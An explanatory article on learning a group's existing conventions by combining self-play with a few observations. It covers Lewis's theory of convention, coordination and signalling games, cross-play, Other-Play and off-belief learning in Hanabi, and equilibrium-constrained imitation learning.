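# Learning a group's existing conventions by combining self-play with observed behaviour

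## Conventions, coordination games and self-play

Researchers often train an artificial agent, a program that chooses actions to pursue a goal, in a simulator before they let it act among people or other programs. The group it then joins usually has settled ways of doing things. Drivers keep left in Britain and right in the United States, and long-time card partners use signals that a stranger would misread. An agent that has practised only with copies of itself will also have settled on a side of the road or a set of signals, and its choice may work as well as any other in the simulator. If the group has made the opposite choice, the agent will coordinate badly with it, however skilled the agent became in training.

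However much the agent knows about cars or card games, it needs information from the group to tell which choice the group made. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, combined practice in the simulator with a small number of observations of the group's behaviour, a method they first released in 2018. Later researchers applied the idea to language, the strategy game Diplomacy, road traffic and the cooperative card game Hanabi. The work relies on a particular notion of convention from philosophy.

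### Lewis's account of convention

The philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) addresses a puzzle about language. Words seem to get their meanings by convention, but if a convention is an agreement, the first speakers would already have needed a language to reach one. Lewis argued that a convention requires a recurring coordination problem, not an agreement. In such a problem, several people must each choose an action, the best choice for each depends on what the others choose, their interests largely coincide, and at least two combinations of choices would work. One of his examples is driving on a winding two-lane road. *Convention for One* (O'Connor, 2026) describes this account as arguably still the received view in philosophy.

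In the smallest version of the road example, two drivers approach each other and choose a side at the same moment. If both keep to their own left, or both to their own right, they pass safely and each receives a payoff of 1. Otherwise each receives 0. Each cell of the table lists driver 1's payoff first.

| | Driver 2 keeps left | Driver 2 keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
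| **Driver 1 keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both drivers keep left. If either driver alone switches to the right, his payoff falls from 1 to 0. Game theorists call a combination in which neither player gains by changing alone an equilibrium. "Both keep right" is an equilibrium for the same reason, and the two are equally good.

A driver's best choice depends on what he expects the other to do. If he thinks the other will keep left with probability p, then keeping left earns him p on average and keeping right earns him 1 − p, so he should keep left whenever p is above one half. At exactly one half, he has no reason to prefer either side. The game therefore has a third equilibrium, in which both drivers choose a side by tossing a coin and each earns one half on average. This equilibrium is not a convention in Lewis's sense, because a driver would lose nothing by departing from it.

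Lewis first defined a convention as a pattern of behaviour in a population, in a recurring situation, that everyone follows, expects the others to follow, and prefers to follow as long as the others do. He then added that the members must rank the possible outcomes in roughly the same way, and that each must want the last remaining person to conform once all the rest do. There must also be an alternative pattern, incompatible with the first, that everyone would have been equally willing to follow if the others had. This last condition captures the arbitrariness of conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on (Sweden drove on the left until 1967). Lewis also required all of this to be common knowledge, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains, means roughly that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. His final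 version replaces "everyone" with "almost everyone", so a convention can survive a few exceptions, such as a driver on the wrong side of the road.

Precedent keeps a convention going. People followed the pattern last time, so each expects the others to follow it again, and that expectation is a reason to do the same. For example, for about a decade the telephone system in Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents fell into a convention that the original caller would call back while the other waited. Newcomers heard about it from others or picked it up by experience.

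Precedents are also ambiguous, as Lewis pointed out, which matters when learning a convention from examples. Suppose Ann rings Bob, the line drops, and Ann rings back. This fits the rule "the original caller rings back", but also "Ann rings back" and perhaps "the older person rings back". If the line drops the next time Bob rings Ann, Bob should ring back under the first rule, but Ann should under the second. People cope because they tend to notice the same similarities between cases, and because several precedents together rule out interpretations that any single one leaves open. A learning program can also use several precedents to rule out interpretations, if its examples vary enough, but it shares people's sense of similarity only to the extent that its design happens to favour the similarities they notice.

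Choosing what signals mean is a coordination problem, like choosing which side of the road to drive on. In the simplest signalling game, which O'Connor takes from Lewis, a sender sees which of two states the world is in and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and picks one of two acts. Both earn 1 if the act suits the state and 0 otherwise. They can let signal a stand for state 1 and signal b for state 2, or the reverse. Either code works perfectly if both players use it, but if they use different codes, the receiver always picks the wrong act.

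Rival conventions need not be equally good. In the stag hunt, which goes back to Rousseau, each of two hunters can join a hunt for a stag or catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, each earns 2 if both hunt the stag, a lone stag hunter earns 0, and a hare is worth 1 whatever the other hunter does. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium. So is both catching hares, because a hunter who expects the other to catch a hare earns 1 by doing the same and 0 by hunting the stag. Lewis counted even this poorer arrangement as a convention. The philosopher Seumas Miller objected that it fails one of Lewis's conditions, because someone catching hares has no wish for the other to do the same.

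Computer scientists mostly avoid such disputes by dropping parts of the definition. Lerer and Peysakhovich treat a convention as one of several possible equilibria in a coordination game, where players do well by matching or fitting each other's choices, and they don't require mutual expectations or common knowledge. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) stays close to Lewis's wording, describing a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that resolves a coordination problem among alternatives, but it also looks for conventions in players' behaviour rather than in their beliefs about one another. This simpler definition seems adequate for an agent that has to join an existing convention. For example, a newcomer to British roads needs to expect oncoming cars on a certain side, but doesn't need to work out what their drivers believe about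 his own beliefs.

### Conventions, social norms and written rules

Much of what regulates group life is not convention in this sense. In *The Rules We Live By*, Cristina Bicchieri (2006) distinguishes conventions by whether a person could gain by breaking the pattern while others keep to it. Her example of a convention is the finger signals that traders on an exchange floor use to show how many shares they want. A trader who makes the wrong sign breaks no obligation and earns no reproach, but she fails to get her shares, and that is enough reason to use the same sign as everyone else.

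Following a social norm means giving something up. Bicchieri retells the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers whose norms obliged a hunter to share his catch with anyone he met. Ik hunters went out alone and in secret to avoid meeting anyone. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of such situations, two people who cooperate earn 2 each, but one who defects while the other cooperates earns 3. Mutual cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium with these payoffs, whereas in the driving game anyone who deviates alone can only lose. On Bicchieri's account, people cooperate because they expect others to comply and believe that others think they should comply too. Those who don't comply may face gossip, open censure or ostracism.

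A written rule differs again because it is codified and officials can impose formal penalties for breaking it. One of Bicchieri's examples is a law against bribing public officers in a country where bribery is widespread and tolerated. Unlike a convention, such a law would still exist even if nobody followed it.

Observation suits conventions best because a convention exists only where people follow it. An observer can learn which side people drive on by watching a road for a few minutes. Someone who watched Ik hunters for the same time would see them hunting alone, but would not see the duty to share that explains why. An observer who studied a record of dealings with the officials in Bicchieri's example would learn to pay bribes.

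The categories overlap, and driving on one side of the road falls under all three. It began as a way to avoid collisions, the law now requires it, and people blame drivers who ignore it because, as Bicchieri notes, their recklessness also harms others. Lewis argued that it is still a convention despite the law. For example, suppose the police fine anyone who drives on the left, reducing their payoff by f. If everyone keeps left anyway, each driver gets 1 − f, while a driver who alone switches to the right avoids the fine but meets oncoming traffic and gets 0. "Everyone keeps left" is therefore still an equilibrium as long as f is less than 1.

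### From two drivers to a learning agent

Real driving is a long sequence of choices in changing circumstances. The standard model for this is a Markov game. At each time step, the world is in some state, such as the positions, speeds and destinations of all the cars. Each player sees some part of the state and chooses an action, such as steering left or braking. The state and the chosen actions determine the probabilities of the next state and give each player a reward, a number that measures how well that step went. A designer might give a driver one point for reaching his destination and subtract several for a crash. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions, not on earlier ones.

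A policy gives an action, or the probabilities of several actions, for each thing a player may observe. For example, "when a car approaches, move to the left-hand lane" could be part of a driver's policy.

In symbols, the game has players 1, …, N, a set S of states and, for each player i, a set Aᵢ of actions. A transition function τ gives the probabilities of the next state for each state s and each combination a of the players' actions. Player i receives the reward Rᵢ(s, a), sees the observation Oᵢ(s), and follows a policy πᵢ that turns observations into actions. The symbol π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of everyone except i. The value of a policy to player i, starting from state s, is the discounted sum of rewards that the player can expect:

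Vᵢ(s, πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rₜ is player i's reward t steps later, E is the average over everything left to chance, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Player i's best response to the others, BR(π₋ᵢ), is the policy πᵢ that maximizes this value. If all other drivers keep left, the best response is to keep left too, and also to stop at obstacles, take the short route and give way where the others expect it. A set of policies is an equilibrium when each is a best response to the rest, that is, when πᵢ belongs to BR(π₋ᵢ) for every player i. Lerer and Peysakhovich require this to hold from every possible state, including those that ordinary play never reaches.

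Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding good policies by trial and error. The program acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy to make actions that led to higher reward more likely. For example, a simulated driver steers at random at first and learns to stay in its lane after many crashes. These methods typically need orders of magnitude more experience than a person does, which is the main reason for training in a simulator.

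The other drivers on the simulated road also need policies. In self-play, all the drivers learn together, usually as copies of a single policy. Early on they collide at random. Once slightly more of them keep left than right, keeping left brings slightly more reward, so more drivers do it, until all the simulated traffic keeps left. With a different random start, all the drivers can end up keeping right instead.

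Behavioural cloning is supervised learning from recordings, without rewards. Given a set of situations and the action someone took in each, the program adjusts its policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. For example, it can learn to keep left at a junction from a recording of a British driver there. It can learn to drive if it has enough recordings, but with only a handful it learns very little about situations they do not contain, because nothing in the procedure penalises crashes.

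### The problem stated

An agent will replace player i in a group whose members already follow policies σ = (σ₁, …, σ_N). It can run a simulator of the game as often as it likes, and it has a small set D of observations of the group. Each observation is a pair (s, aₖ), where s is a state and aₖ is the action that some member k took in it. For example, a pair might record that a driver steered left at a junction when a car was approaching. Using the simulator and D, the agent must find a best response to the other members' policies σ₋ᵢ, which is a policy πᵢ that maximizes Vᵢ(s₀, πᵢ, σ₋ᵢ), where s₀ is the initial state.

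However, the agent does not have access to σ₋ᵢ. It can simulate any drivers it can construct, but not the ones it will meet, and it is not allowed to practise with those drivers on the real road. If it were, ordinary reinforcement learning would eventually find the best response, but only after many real collisions. The agent also cannot simply copy the group, because D is too small for behavioural cloning to produce a competent driver.

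Lerer and Peysakhovich make the problem tractable by assuming that σ is an equilibrium, meaning that the group already has a stable convention and each member is responding as well as possible to the others. A few recorded actions are compatible with an enormous number of ways the rest of the group might behave, but no group would keep up most of these, because some member could do better by changing. Usually far fewer equilibria fit the same actions. The formulation also holds σ fixed, so only the newcomer adapts. This leaves out the possibility that human drivers might adjust to a hesitant or eccentric machine, for better or worse.

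The measure of success in this task is the reward an agent earns after joining the group. A high score with copies of itself does not count, whichever side of the road the copies have all learned to drive on.

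## Why self-play alone misses the group's convention

Programs that learned by self-play have beaten the best human players at Go and poker. With two players, both games are zero-sum, meaning whatever one player wins, the other loses. Such games can have many equilibria, as coordination games can, but it doesn't matter which one a program learns.

### Why any equilibrium will do in a zero-sum game

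In one variant of rock-paper-scissors, players can make rock with either hand, and the loser pays the winner 1. A player who chooses each shape with probability 1/3 breaks even on average against any opponent. The choice of hand doesn't affect the payoff, so the game has many equilibria, with all rocks left-handed, all right-handed, or any mixture of the two. If a program that learned left-handed rocks meets one that learned right-handed rocks, both still break even on average, as they did in training.

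The same holds in every two-player zero-sum game. Write u(x, y) for what player 1 wins from player 2 when they use strategies x and y, and suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Player 1 cannot gain by switching from x to x′ in the first equilibrium, so u(x′, y) ≤ u(x, y). Player 2, who wants u to be small, cannot gain by switching from y′ to y in the second, so u(x′, y′) ≤ u(x′, y). Together these give

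u(x′, y′) ≤ u(x′, y) ≤ u(x, y)

Swapping the two equilibria in the argument gives u(x, y) ≤ u(x, y′) ≤ u(x′, y′). All four quantities are therefore equal, and game theorists call this common number the value of the game. Player 1 can take his strategy from one equilibrium and player 2 from the other, and neither does worse. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) credit this interchangeability to John Nash in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*.

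An equilibrium strategy also protects player 1 against opponents who have not learned an equilibrium. If he uses x, player 2 cannot push his winnings below the value of the game, though some other strategy might win more from a weak opponent. Lerer and Peysakhovich give this guarantee as the reason self-play works in such games, provided that training converges.

### Incompatible conventions

The proof fails for the driving game because one driver's gain is not the other's loss. Self-play is equally likely to end with everyone on the left or everyone on the right, so an agent trained this way will score 1 in British traffic after half of all training runs and 0 after the other half. Its training score is 1 in both cases. Treutlein and colleagues give the example of robots that can avoid a collision by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. Self-play teaches each robot to swerve one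 way or the other, and robots from separate runs crash half the time.

Lerer and Peysakhovich treat a convention as a full set of policies for the group. Two conventions, π and π′, are incompatible if the compound policy (πᵢ, π′₋ᵢ), in which player i follows π and everyone else follows π′, is not an equilibrium. Driving on the left and driving on the right are incompatible because a lone left-hand driver among right-hand drivers would do better to switch.

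This definition leaves out how much the players lose from the mixture. If two drivers who choose different sides only have to slow down, and each gets 0.99 instead of 1, keeping left and keeping right still count as incompatible, just as they do when a mismatch kills both drivers. The definition also leaves out which players lose. In the stag hunt, a newcomer who has learned to catch hares earns 1 among stag hunters, as he did in training, while the partner who relied on him gets 0 instead of 2.

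Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, put sizes into the definition. They consider tasks in which both players receive the same reward, and write J(π, π′) for the reward that individual policies π and π′ earn together. A convention is then a set of policies rather than a single equilibrium, and two margins, ε and δ, determine which policies belong together:

- Within a convention, any two policies must earn J(π, π′) ≥ min(J(π, π), J(π′, π′)) − ε.
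- Across two conventions, any two policies must earn J(π, π′) ≤ min(J(π, π), J(π′, π′)) − δ, where δ is larger than ε.

Suppose two cautious British drivers earn 1 with each other, two brisk ones earn 0.95, and a mixed pair earns 0.93. The mixed pair earns only 0.02 less than the lower of the two same-style scores, so with ε = 0.02 both styles belong to one convention. If either kind of driver earns 0 when meeting an American who drives on the right, the shortfall is at least 0.95, so δ can be as large as 0.95. A researcher interested only in crashes can set δ high and ignore differences in braking.

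Real populations may not divide neatly into separate conventions. If one agent speaks only English, another only French and a third both, the third works well with each of the others, but those two fail with each other. In that case, no way of assigning the three to separate conventions satisfies both margins. In a later version of the paper, Sriraman and colleagues let conventions overlap, so a bilingual agent can belong to two.

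### Reading a cross-play matrix

To find out whether a training method produces incompatible conventions, researchers run it several times, usually changing only the seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices. They then pair the first player from run i with the second player from run j and enter the average score in row i and column j of a table. Four runs of self-play on the driving game might give this cross-play matrix:

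| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Run 2** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Run 3** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Run 4** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual summary, which is the mean of the diagonal minus the mean of the other cells. Here the diagonal averages 1 and the other twelve cells average one third, so the gap is two thirds. The blocks are more informative than the gap because they show that there are two conventions and which runs learned each. Lerer and Peysakhovich found two such groups among training runs in a traffic simulation.

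The runs are not already sorted into blocks, so Sriraman and colleagues use a clustering algorithm to group policies whose rows are similar. Each row shows how well one policy does with all the others. The user has to choose the number of groups. Sriraman and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it relies only on scores, since policies can differ in ways that the scores do not reflect.

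A cross-play matrix also covers only the conventions that training reached, which may not include the group's own. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that driving agents from five separate runs, transferred from Boston to Singapore, did about as well with each other as with copies of themselves. This is good evidence that the agents' habits do not depend on the seed, but weaker evidence that they suit Singapore's drivers, because every run could share a habit that local people lack.

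### The lever game and Other-Play

One response to incompatible conventions is to train agents not to depend on arbitrary choices. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, imagine designers who build agents separately, as rival makers of self-driving cars do. The designers may agree on a learning method but not on the policies it produces, and their agents must cooperate the first time they meet, a problem called zero-shot coordination.

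The main example is a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn something only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. The players share no labels for the nine, so "the third lever" means nothing to a stranger.

Self-play settles on one of the nine levers with a reward of 1, because the tenth has a reward of only 0.9. The agent gets 1 with its training partner, but it averages only 1/9, or about 0.11, with an agent from another run that settled on one of the nine independently. Agents that haven't trained together can reliably coordinate only on the tenth lever, which self-play never chooses.

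Other-Play changes the training so that the tenth lever wins. The designer first lists the game's symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling actions and situations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Here, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. Before each training game, the program draws a random relabelling for each player, and each player then sees and acts on its own relabelled version of the game. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the rest. In symbols, where φ is a random symmetry and π¹ and π² are the two players' policies, the program maximizes

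E[J(π¹, φ(π²))]

In Other-Play training, a pair that always pulls "lever 3" no longer earns 1 each time. The relabelling sends the partner to any of the nine levers with equal probability, so the pair earns 1/9 on average. Relabelling doesn't affect the tenth lever, so a pair that pulls it always earns 0.9. Other-Play agents therefore learn to pull the tenth lever, including with partners from other training runs.

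Suppose the agent joins a community whose members all pull the same one of the nine levers. The self-play agent has a one in nine chance of having learned that lever, and the Other-Play agent has no chance.

| Partner | Self-play agent earns | Other-Play agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training partner | 1 | 0.9 |
| An agent from a separate run of the same method | 0.11 | 0.9 |
| A community settled on one of the nine equal levers | 0.11 | 0 |

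The driving game has no equivalent of the tenth lever. Left and right are symmetric, so during Other-Play training the partner is equally likely to appear on either side, and every policy earns one half on average. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a game where two agents must pick the same card without communicating, and addresses it by letting each agent observe where the other directs its attention. If drivers could also slow down for a safe payoff of 0.8, Other-Play would teach them to do that. This would keep them safe with strangers, but they would also slow down needlessly in a country where everyone already keeps left.

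### Other-Play in Hanabi

In Hanabi, players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees the others' hands but not her own. Together they try to play the cards of each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On her turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of a limited number of hints to point out all the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. Three wrong plays end the game. Because hints are scarce, good players use conventions to give them extra meaning.

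Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, so Hu and colleagues used the reshufflings of the five colours as their symmetries. They added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the leading learning method for Hanabi. They also tested a version of SAD with an extra task, predicting whether each card was playable. They trained twelve agents in each category, with different seeds and network designs, and obtained these average scores in two-player games:

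| Method | With training partner | With partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical and give no sign that plain SAD agents scored about a tenth as much with each other's partners. In one case, an agent hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but another agent would respond to that hint by playing the second card. Other-Play removed much of this mismatch, though the extra task alone helped slightly more.

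Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The members averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, although the self-play agent had scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in seed. An agent's score with partners from other training runs was therefore a poor guide to its score with people. Even the Other-Play agent did much worse with the club members than agents of its type did with each other.

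Other-Play does not remove all arbitrary conventions. An agent can still use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", because reshuffling the colours does not change that rule. Treutlein and colleagues proved that Other-Play can have several best policies that fail when paired with each other, and suggested this as a possible cause of the gap of more than 8 points in the second row. Designers could agree in advance on a rule for choosing among these policies, but that rule would be another arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid. Designers would also need to know the game's symmetries beforehand.

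Different developers would also write different code, but most tests vary only the random seed. To check whether this matters, Wolski and colleagues trained 176 Other-Play policies with 22 versions of the code for another cooperative game, Yokai, and kept the 11 versions that learned to play competently. Partners from different versions averaged 4.85 points and partners from different runs of the same version averaged 4.89, which is not a meaningful difference.

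### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) addresses the problem through the meaning of actions instead of the game's symmetries. It illustrates the method with a small game in which Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob does not. Alice can switch on a light or leave it off, both without penalty. She can also remove a wall so that Bob sees the pet, for a penalty of 5, or end the game for a reward of 1. If she has not ended it, Bob can guess the animal, for a shared reward of 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or stop for a reward of 0.5.

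In self-play, the pair learns to use the light as a code and earns 10. Some runs learn "on means cat" and others "on means dog", so when Hu and colleagues paired agents from ten runs, the cross-play matrix was a checkerboard of 10s and −10s. Off-belief learning avoids the code as follows:

1. The designer fixes a starting policy, usually one that acts completely at random.
2. At each decision, the program works out what the hidden part of the game is likely to be as if the starting policy had produced all past actions. A random Alice would switch on the light for cats and dogs alike, so the light gives Bob no information. If Bob sees the pet, he knows what it is, whoever removed the wall.
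3. The program chooses the action that earns the most on this belief, assuming that all players will use the new policy, not the random one, from then on.

Whether the light is on or off, Bob has an even chance of guessing correctly. Guessing is worth 0 on average, so he stops and takes 0.5. Using the light is therefore worth 0.5 to Alice, and ending the game is worth 1. Removing the wall is worth 10 − 5 = 5, because Bob will then see the pet and guess correctly, so she removes it. This choice depends on treating the past and future separately. If Alice expected Bob to keep acting at random even after seeing the pet, removing the wall would be a waste, and she would end the game.

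The resulting first-level policy uses actions only for their literal content. To train the second level, the designer replaces the random policy with the first-level one and repeats the procedure. A first-level Hanabi player tends to give hints about useful cards, so a second-level player can treat a hint as a sign that the card is useful. Each further level adds one more step of interpretation. Hu and colleagues proved that in turn-based games, a given starting policy leads to exactly one policy at the next level, apart from errors in training. In Hanabi, the first level, which has no conventions, scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play, and the fourth scored 24.10 and 23.76.

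The guarantee does not cover players who act at the same time. Hu and colleagues give a counterexample with the same payoffs as the driving game. It has only one step, so there are no past actions to interpret, and off-belief learning is the same as self-play and can end on either side. They suggest treating simultaneous moves as a sequence in which the second player cannot see the first player's move. But if the starting policy is random, the second driver expects left and right equally often and has no reason to prefer either.

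A simpler technique has since matched these specialised methods. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a larger than usual bonus for keeping their actions random, then tested them using only their most probable actions. They proved that with a large enough bonus, an idealised form of training reaches the same policy from any starting point, and that this policy treats symmetrical options alike. They reported higher cross-play scores in Hanabi than any earlier method had achieved. In Yokai, however, agents played extremely badly when the bonus was large enough to make all runs agree.

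Language models have learned many conventions from human text, but none for the particular light in the cat-and-dog game. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave several models this game. Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat", while OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, guessed "dog" and described that reading as the natural convention. On average, pairs of different models earned well below the 5 points available from removing the wall. When the researchers gave both models the same written principles of coordination, the models took the safe 5 points.

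### Why a settled group is different

Zero-shot coordination assumes that the partner has also prepared to meet strangers. Drivers in Britain haven't done this; they keep left because other drivers do, and a newcomer couldn't work out which side to use by analysing the road's symmetries. Sriraman and colleagues object to Other-Play on similar grounds, arguing that people often settle on conventions that grew out of their own circumstances and past dealings, even when the game offers an option that stands out.

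Hanabi players who meet online are such a group, and they publish and teach their conventions. Fukushima and Puphal measured how much less often a group's plays fail than one would expect from the literal content of the hints. The difference was 1.57 percentage points for first-level off-belief agents, 21.68 for fifth-level agents and 26.16 for people. Much of the human advantage came from hints that point to a card other than the one they touch. For cards played straight after a colour hint to a different card, the difference was 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for fifth-level agents. The fifth-level agents scored higher on average than the people, so greater skill does not explain this.

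In the lever game, it is possible to calculate the most that any method can achieve without observing the group. Suppose that a community is equally likely to have settled on any of the nine equal levers, and that a newcomer pulls lever k with probability pₖ. Its average earnings are

(p₁ + p₂ + … + p₉) / 9

The probabilities add up to at most 1, so the newcomer cannot earn more than 1/9 on average, however long it trains and whatever algorithm it uses. In the driving game, the same calculation gives a limit of one half. A newcomer that sees one member of the community pull a lever can copy that choice and earn 1.

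## What a few observations can settle

In the lever game, a newcomer can learn the whole convention from one observation because the community makes only one choice. Conventions for driving or talking cover many situations, and a small sample includes only a few of them. Such a sample can still be enough to identify the convention if the group is playing an equilibrium, as Lerer and Peysakhovich assume, because a game usually has far fewer equilibria than policies.

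Suppose ten drivers each choose a side of the road, and each earns a point for every other driver on the same side. They can choose in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. If no driver chooses at random, only "all left" and "all right" are equilibria, because in any other split someone gains by switching. Even with five on each side, a driver who switches goes from four points to five. Seeing one driver keep left leaves 512 possibilities if the drivers might do anything, but only "all left" if they are in one of these two equilibria.

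How much one observation reveals about a group's other conventions depends on how strongly the choice in one situation constrains the choices in others. If two islands have no ferry between them, drivers could keep left on one and right on the other, so watching the first island reveals nothing about the second. With m separate choices of this kind, there are 2ᵐ equilibria, and the observer has to see every choice. If each observation shows one choice at random, seeing all of them takes about 519 observations on average for m = 100. On a connected road network, by contrast, drivers who changed sides at every junction would keep crossing oncoming traffic, so the side they use at one junction is good evidence about the rest.

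### Choosing the equilibrium that fits best

Ideally, the agent would list every equilibrium of the game and choose the one that makes the recorded actions most probable. Lerer and Peysakhovich write this as a constrained maximization over sets of policies π:

maximize Σᵢ Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎∈Dᵢ log πᵢ(s, a)

subject to πᵢ ∈ BR(π₋ᵢ) for every player i

Here Dᵢ is the part of the data that records player i's actions, and πᵢ(s, a) is the probability that i's policy takes action a in state s. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. For example, if the data show a driver keeping left three times, those three actions have probability 1 under "everyone keeps left", 1/8 under the coin-tossing equilibrium, and 0 under "everyone keeps right", so the agent should keep left.

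The first line on its own is behavioural cloning. The agent could then fit each player separately, and recordings of one driver would give no information about the others. The second line, the equilibrium condition, connects the players by requiring each one's policy to suit everyone else's.

The driving game has only three candidates to compare, but this approach becomes intractable in larger games. A player with five actions in each of 100 situations has 5¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹. To check a single candidate, the agent must also work out a best response for every player, which can take a full run of reinforcement learning each time. The agent also can't easily move from one equilibrium to another in small steps, because most of the policies in between are not equilibria. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore use self-play to search for an equilibrium, and use the data to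 make it more likely to arrive at the right one.

### Counting the possible codes

In one experiment, a speaker knows which of three coloured landmarks is the goal and can send one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to go to that landmark. If every landmark has its own symbol, there are 20 choices for the first, 19 for the second and 18 for the third, giving 6,840 possible codes.

Without the equilibrium assumption, there would be far more possibilities to consider. The speaker has 20³ = 8,000 ways to assign symbols to landmarks, and a listener who picks a landmark for each symbol has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Together they have about 28 trillion combinations, and in most of them the two misunderstand each other.

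Each newly observed name removes most of the remaining codes. If each observation shows the name of a landmark chosen at random, the numbers are as follows:

| Names known | Codes still possible | Average observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,840 | 0 |
| One | 342 | 1 |
| Two | 18 | 2.5 |
| Three | 1 | 5.5 |

The first observation always shows a new name. The next shows a different name with probability 2/3, so seeing a second name takes 1.5 more observations on average, and seeing the third takes another 3. Ten observations include all three names about 95% of the time.

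A newcomer who takes the listener's place can manage with two names, while one who takes the speaker's place needs all three. After two names, eighteen codes are still possible, but the listener's best response to all of them is to take any unfamiliar symbol to mean the third landmark. The agent has to find a best response, and it can sometimes do that before it has identified the equilibrium.

The figure of 6,840 is a minimum because it leaves out codes with several symbols for one landmark. If the group might use such synonyms, the listener can no longer rely on elimination. The count also leaves out poor equilibria, such as one in which the speaker always sends the same symbol and the listener ignores it.

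One recording of a driver passing an oncoming car is enough to show an agent which side of the road the group drives on. A recording of the same driver waiting in a car park doesn't help, because it fits both conventions. If one recording in ten shows cars passing each other, the agent will need ten recordings on average to learn the convention.

### Why copying is not enough

The speaker's whole policy in this game is three choices, so copying can work. Copying works less well over a long sequence of actions, because mistakes lead to situations that the recordings do not cover.

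Suppose a copier makes a mistake with probability ε at each of H steps, and each mistake can lose it one point at that step and every later one. A mistake at the first step can lose H points, one at the second H − 1, and so on, so the expected loss is at most ε(H + (H − 1) + … + 1), or about εH²/2. With ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.55 points over 10 steps and about 50 over 100.

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, prove a bound proportional to εH² for cloning a whole group's behaviour. If the learner also practises in the environment and adjusts its policy until the results resemble the recordings, the bound is proportional to εH. This is one reason to combine recordings with a simulator.

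The paper's main result concerns a difficulty that remains even when the copy is perfect. A mediator, such as a navigation app, recommends actions to a group and learns from the recommendations of an expert, such as an earlier version of the app. If everyone follows the recommendations, a copy that matches the expert in every recorded situation serves the group equally well. But drivers who think they know a better route may ignore the app, and whether their detour is faster depends on what the app then recommends to the other drivers.

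Tang and colleagues construct a game in which the expert's recommendations always lead along one path. If one player disobeys at the start, the game enters a state that never occurs in the recordings. The expert's advice there would have made disobedience unprofitable, but the copy has no examples of that advice and may reward the player who disobeyed. Although the copy matches the expert exactly in every recorded state, that player's gain from disobeying can grow in proportion to the length of the game. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because obedient players never reach the missing state.

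A newcomer to a road joins the group instead of advising it, but faces a similar gap. To decide whether to pull out in front of a bus, it must know whether the driver would brake, and recordings of people who never pull out do not show this. The equilibrium assumption helps because it also covers states the group never visits, and a bus driver who wants to avoid a crash will brake. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent can work this out because its simulator includes the rewards, which Tang and colleagues' mediator does not have. If several reactions would be sensible, the agent may still predict the wrong one.

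A recorded action can also be wrong for the newcomer even in a familiar situation. A lorry that copies the gaps cars leave will follow too closely, because it takes longer to stop. If it practises in a simulator that penalises crashes, it can learn to leave more room while still keeping to the side of the road shown in the recordings.

Tang and colleagues offer two remedies for the missing states. The first requires every state to make up at least a share β of the expert's recordings. Plain cloning then has a guarantee, but the guarantee worsens in proportion to 1/β, which can grow exponentially with the length of the game. Their algorithm MALICE removes this factor by giving more weight to recorded states that disobedience would make common. The second remedy, BLADES, lets the learner ask the expert what it would recommend in any state that disobedience leads to. They left practical versions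 of both algorithms to future work.

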